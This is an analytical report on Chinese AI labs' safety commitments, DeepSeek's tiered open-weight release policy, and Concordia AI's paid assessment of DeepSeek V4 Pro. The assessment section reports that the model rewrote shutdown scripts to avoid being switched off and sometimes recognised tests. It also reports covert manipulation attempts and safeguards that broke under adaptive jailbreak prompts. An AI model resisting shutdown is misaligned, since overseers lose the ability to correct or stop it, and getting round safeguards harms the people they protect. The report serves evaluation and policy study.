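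"Unconfirmed" means that it is uncertain whether the company endorsed the AIIA commitments, not that it refused to sign. The entries for Moonshot and ByteDance come from Concordia AI's newsletter. "None known" is weak evidence, because the SemiAnalysis totals were reported without naming the companies that published the 31 results.

| Developer | Framework published | Commitments signed | Latest known safety disclosure or measure |
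|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025; version 2.0 in July 2026 | Company pledges do not apply; member of CnAISDA | Version 2.0 of its framework, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Policy summary, 3 December 2026 | AIIA (2024) | Policy summary, 3 December 2026 |
| Z.ai | None by 3 June 2026 | Seoul (2024), AIIA (2024) | Open-weight guidance written with Concordia AI, November 2026 |
| Alibaba | None by 3 June 2026 | AIIA (2024) | Information on its models' tendency to act against their developers' aims, by June 2026 |
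| Moonshot | None by late 2025 | AIIA unconfirmed | Limits on Kimi's use for cyber offence, October 2026 |
| MiniMax | None by late 2025 | AIIA (2024), Seoul (2025) | None known |
| Tencent | None by late 2025 | AIIA (2024) | None known |
| ByteDance | None by late 2025 | AIIA unconfirmed | New safety department, October 2026 |
| Baidu | None by late 2025 | AIIA (2024) | None known |
| StepFun | None by late 2025 | AIIA unconfirmed | None known |

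## DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 and the release decisions before it

In 2026 Z.ai and Moonshot each changed how they built or released a model because of its hacking abilities, without any known framework to guide them. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December is the first known attempt by a Chinese company to set out in advance how it will make such decisions.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In August, Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai apparently released the weights between mid-August and the end of September, since *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) treated GLM-5.3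 as an open-weight model on 30 September. That article covers a report by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, that criticised the model's safeguards as weak.

The delay gave security teams a head start, but the open version was still less safe than the hosted one. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The download includes the refusal training but not those systems.

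Moonshot's change does affect the downloadable version of its model. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

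Neither company is known to have said beforehand which result would stop a release. Moonshot evidently found 81% acceptable, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have accepted 90.5%.

### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek had disclosed little about its testing before this year. It had signed the AIIA commitments but not the Seoul commitments, and it received an F in the July 2026 index. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites a newspaper report that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

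The new document is a 12-page summary of an internal policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means using persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale. Loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves without human involvement. The Shanghai framework sets red lines for the same dangers, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refers to that framework's red-line categories.

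DeepSeek distributes its models as downloadable weights and as a service through its website and API. The company will assess and approve each channel separately, because the downloadable weights do not include the filters that run on its servers. A model approved for the website does not automatically qualify for open release.

According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's evaluators assess each risk by asking what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For a cyberattack on a hospital, they would first check whether the model can break into the network, then whether it tries to do so when asked or without being asked, and finally whether the safeguards stop the attack.

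DeepSeek separates ability from inclination because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that also shows that tendency. For an open release, though, a good result on inclination provides little reassurance, because users can retrain the model to behave differently.

DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate in all four areas with the service-level safeguards switched off, but this may not be enough. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also try to retrain an open model for harmful purposes before release, and neither ChinaTechNews nor Liu mentions such a step when describing DeepSeek's test.

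The evaluators then combine the results into a risk estimate. They record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much this release would add to existing risk, and how much it would add to the cumulative total. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model as planned. It can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

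### The safeguards and the model card

DeepSeek plans protections at three levels. During training, it will check where its data comes from, filter out harmful material and teach the model safer behaviour. On its own service, it will add external filters. For open weights, it will use licence terms that forbid the harms covered by the policy, give information to people who deploy the model, and watch for reports of problems after release.

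The measures for open weights are the weakest of these. Licence terms may influence a company with a reputation to protect, but they will not stop a criminal. Reports of problems can help DeepSeek improve its next model, but they cannot change weights it has already published. Most of the protection therefore has to come from training or from a decision not to publish the weights.

DeepSeek also promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. The card will describe the model's design, training data, intended uses and known limits. It will also include a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy, along with the risks covered, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators) and the reasons for the release. Anyone can check whether DeepSeek keeps this promise by looking for the statement in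 its next model card.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading frontier models, which companies offer only through controlled services. L1 is for models below the strongest open-weight model, L2 for those that match or exceed it but remain below the frontier, and L3 for those that reach or exceed the frontier.

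In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of cyberattack skills, and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek wants to publish the weights of three new models.

| Invented model | Score | Tier | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | L1 | Pass the applicable safety tests, including the one without service-level safeguards |
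| Model B | 70 | L2 | Pass the same tests, complete a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| Model C | 85 | L3 | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin, record the margin internally and get the committee's approval |

For Model B, DeepSeek must give priority to safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. It could offer Model C on its own website while keeping the weights private, provided its separate assessment of the online service allowed this.

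DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed scores, so the real classification is less mechanical than the example. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company also sets a separate tier for each risk area. A model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks, and the L3 conditions would then apply to its weights. This is sensible because a model with mediocre overall results may still be the best available at one dangerous task.

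### How a rival's release changes the tier

If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 75, Model B, at 70, falls below the strongest open-weight model and moves from L2 to L1. DeepSeek can now publish Model B without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although the model is no less capable than before. Similarly, if the best closed model improves from 80 to 90, Model C moves from L3 to L2.

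The case for relative tiers is that withholding Model B would now achieve little. A criminal who wants help with an attack can download the rival's stronger model, so DeepSeek's release adds only a small risk. Withholding Model B would also deprive researchers and defenders of a useful model. DeepSeek adds that open weights allow organisations to keep their data on their own computers. Relative tiers are also easier to check than a vague limit on danger, because outsiders can run the same tests on DeepSeek's model and its open-weight rivals.

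This argument assumes that two models with similar scores are equally dangerous in practice. But Model B might be cheaper to run than the rival's model, or easier to retrain. Despite its lower overall score, Model B might also do well at a step in an attack where the rival's model fails. In these cases, the added risk could be considerable.

A more serious objection is that every strong open release makes the next one easier to justify, even if society has become no better at coping with the danger. Two companies could keep overtaking each other, adding a small risk each time, until both were publishing models that neither would have released at the start. A company whose committee rejected a model could also wait for a less careful rival to publish a better one, then release its own.

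The threshold for L2 can rise quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, while its predecessor scored 33%. If each had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in its time, a DeepSeek model scoring 60% would have dropped from L2 or higher to L1 on the day Moonshot published the new weights.

The red-line analysis fixes part of this problem. The red lines do not depend on what competitors release, so DeepSeek cannot release an L2 or L3 model merely because a rival's model is almost as dangerous. The record of cumulative risk should also help evaluators notice when many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

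But the extra analysis applies only from L2 upwards. Once a rival has published a stronger model, DeepSeek no longer has to do this analysis for Model B, even if the rival's model has crossed a red line and Model B is close behind. DeepSeek would still have to test Model B without safeguards and could still decide that the risk was unacceptable, but it is unclear what would lead to that decision without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring the analysis for any model above a fixed capability level, whatever its tier.

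### Who can check DeepSeek's decisions

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to oversee and carry out the policy. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that any L2 or L3 model needs the committee's approval before open release, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

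A committee of employees can make good decisions because its members know the models well. But they work for a company that benefits from releasing those models, and some come from the teams that build and sell the product. DeepSeek will separate the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should make it harder for a launch date to influence the test results. The committee will still not be independent, because it and both groups answer to the same company. A permanent outside member with access to all the results would be a stronger check than occasionally inviting an outsider.

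The rule for L3 models is the hardest to verify. DeepSeek must record the safety margin internally but has not promised to publish the full analysis. The model card should give the main results and the reasons for the release. Outsiders would therefore learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient, but they might not learn how large it was or how the company measured it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model nearly helped someone make a weapon could be dangerous. DeepSeek could still show the analysis to an outside evaluator or a government body in confidence. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are expected to share sensitive details with trusted parties in this way, but neither 程 nor ChinaTechNews mentions such an arrangement for the L3 margin.

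The public also has only the summary, so it cannot tell whether the full policy contains stricter rules or exceptions. Liu doubts that AI companies in general will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit. The policy's first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model that its competitors would be willing to release.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

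DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, the August version of its flagship open-weight model. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, shortly before DeepSeek published its policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results. DeepSeek could not change or block the findings, and the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

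Concordia AI tested the model for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluators used standard tests and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and ran the model with and without additional guardrails. They compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They checked whether it had seen test questions during training, and read its logs for signs that it had cheated or recognised a test.

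The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it scored above human baselines on some tests and could help with laboratory problems and interpret DNA sequences. Its knowledge of chemistry was extensive but did not match that of the strongest models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It also avoided harmful persuasion more often than that version did, but less often than the other models.

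The most worrying result was that, without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, so it might have behaved better or worse in real use. Concordia AI also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, so its resistance to shutdown did not mean that it could escape human control.

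The model's safety scores also fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers kept adapting their prompts to get around its safeguards. External guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk area.

Under DeepSeek's new tiers, the same results would probably have placed this model at L1 in every area, because stronger open-weight models already existed. The company could then have published the weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, despite the shutdown result. The tiers depend on how capable a model is, but Concordia AI warns that a less capable model can still be risky to deploy. Much would therefore depend on how seriously DeepSeek took its separate tests of inclination.

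The assessment could not have influenced the August release because it appeared about three months later. Tencent chose a better time for outside testing. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. Concordia AI also tested DeepSeek's model through an API, without altering it. Its results therefore describe the model without guardrails, but not what a skilled team could make of it by retraining the weights.

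Concordia AI's other work creates possible conflicts of interest in its role as an independent evaluator. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework, whose red-line categories DeepSeek now uses, and it surveys and rates the companies that might hire it. It also wrote guidance on open weights with employees of Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models in the comparison. Concordia AI might want DeepSeek to look good because DeepSeek is a client and uses its ideas, or it might be inclined to favour Z.ai. The unflattering results on shutdown and safeguards suggest that it did not simply write what its client wanted to hear, but these interests could still have influenced its choice of tests in subtler ways.

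Other researchers can check Concordia AI's assessment more easily than most paid evaluations because they can download the model and run their own tests. FAR.AI, an American research group, had tested V4 Pro before Concordia AI published its assessment. Stan reports that FAR.AI found the built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, which supports Concordia AI's finding that determined attackers could get around them.
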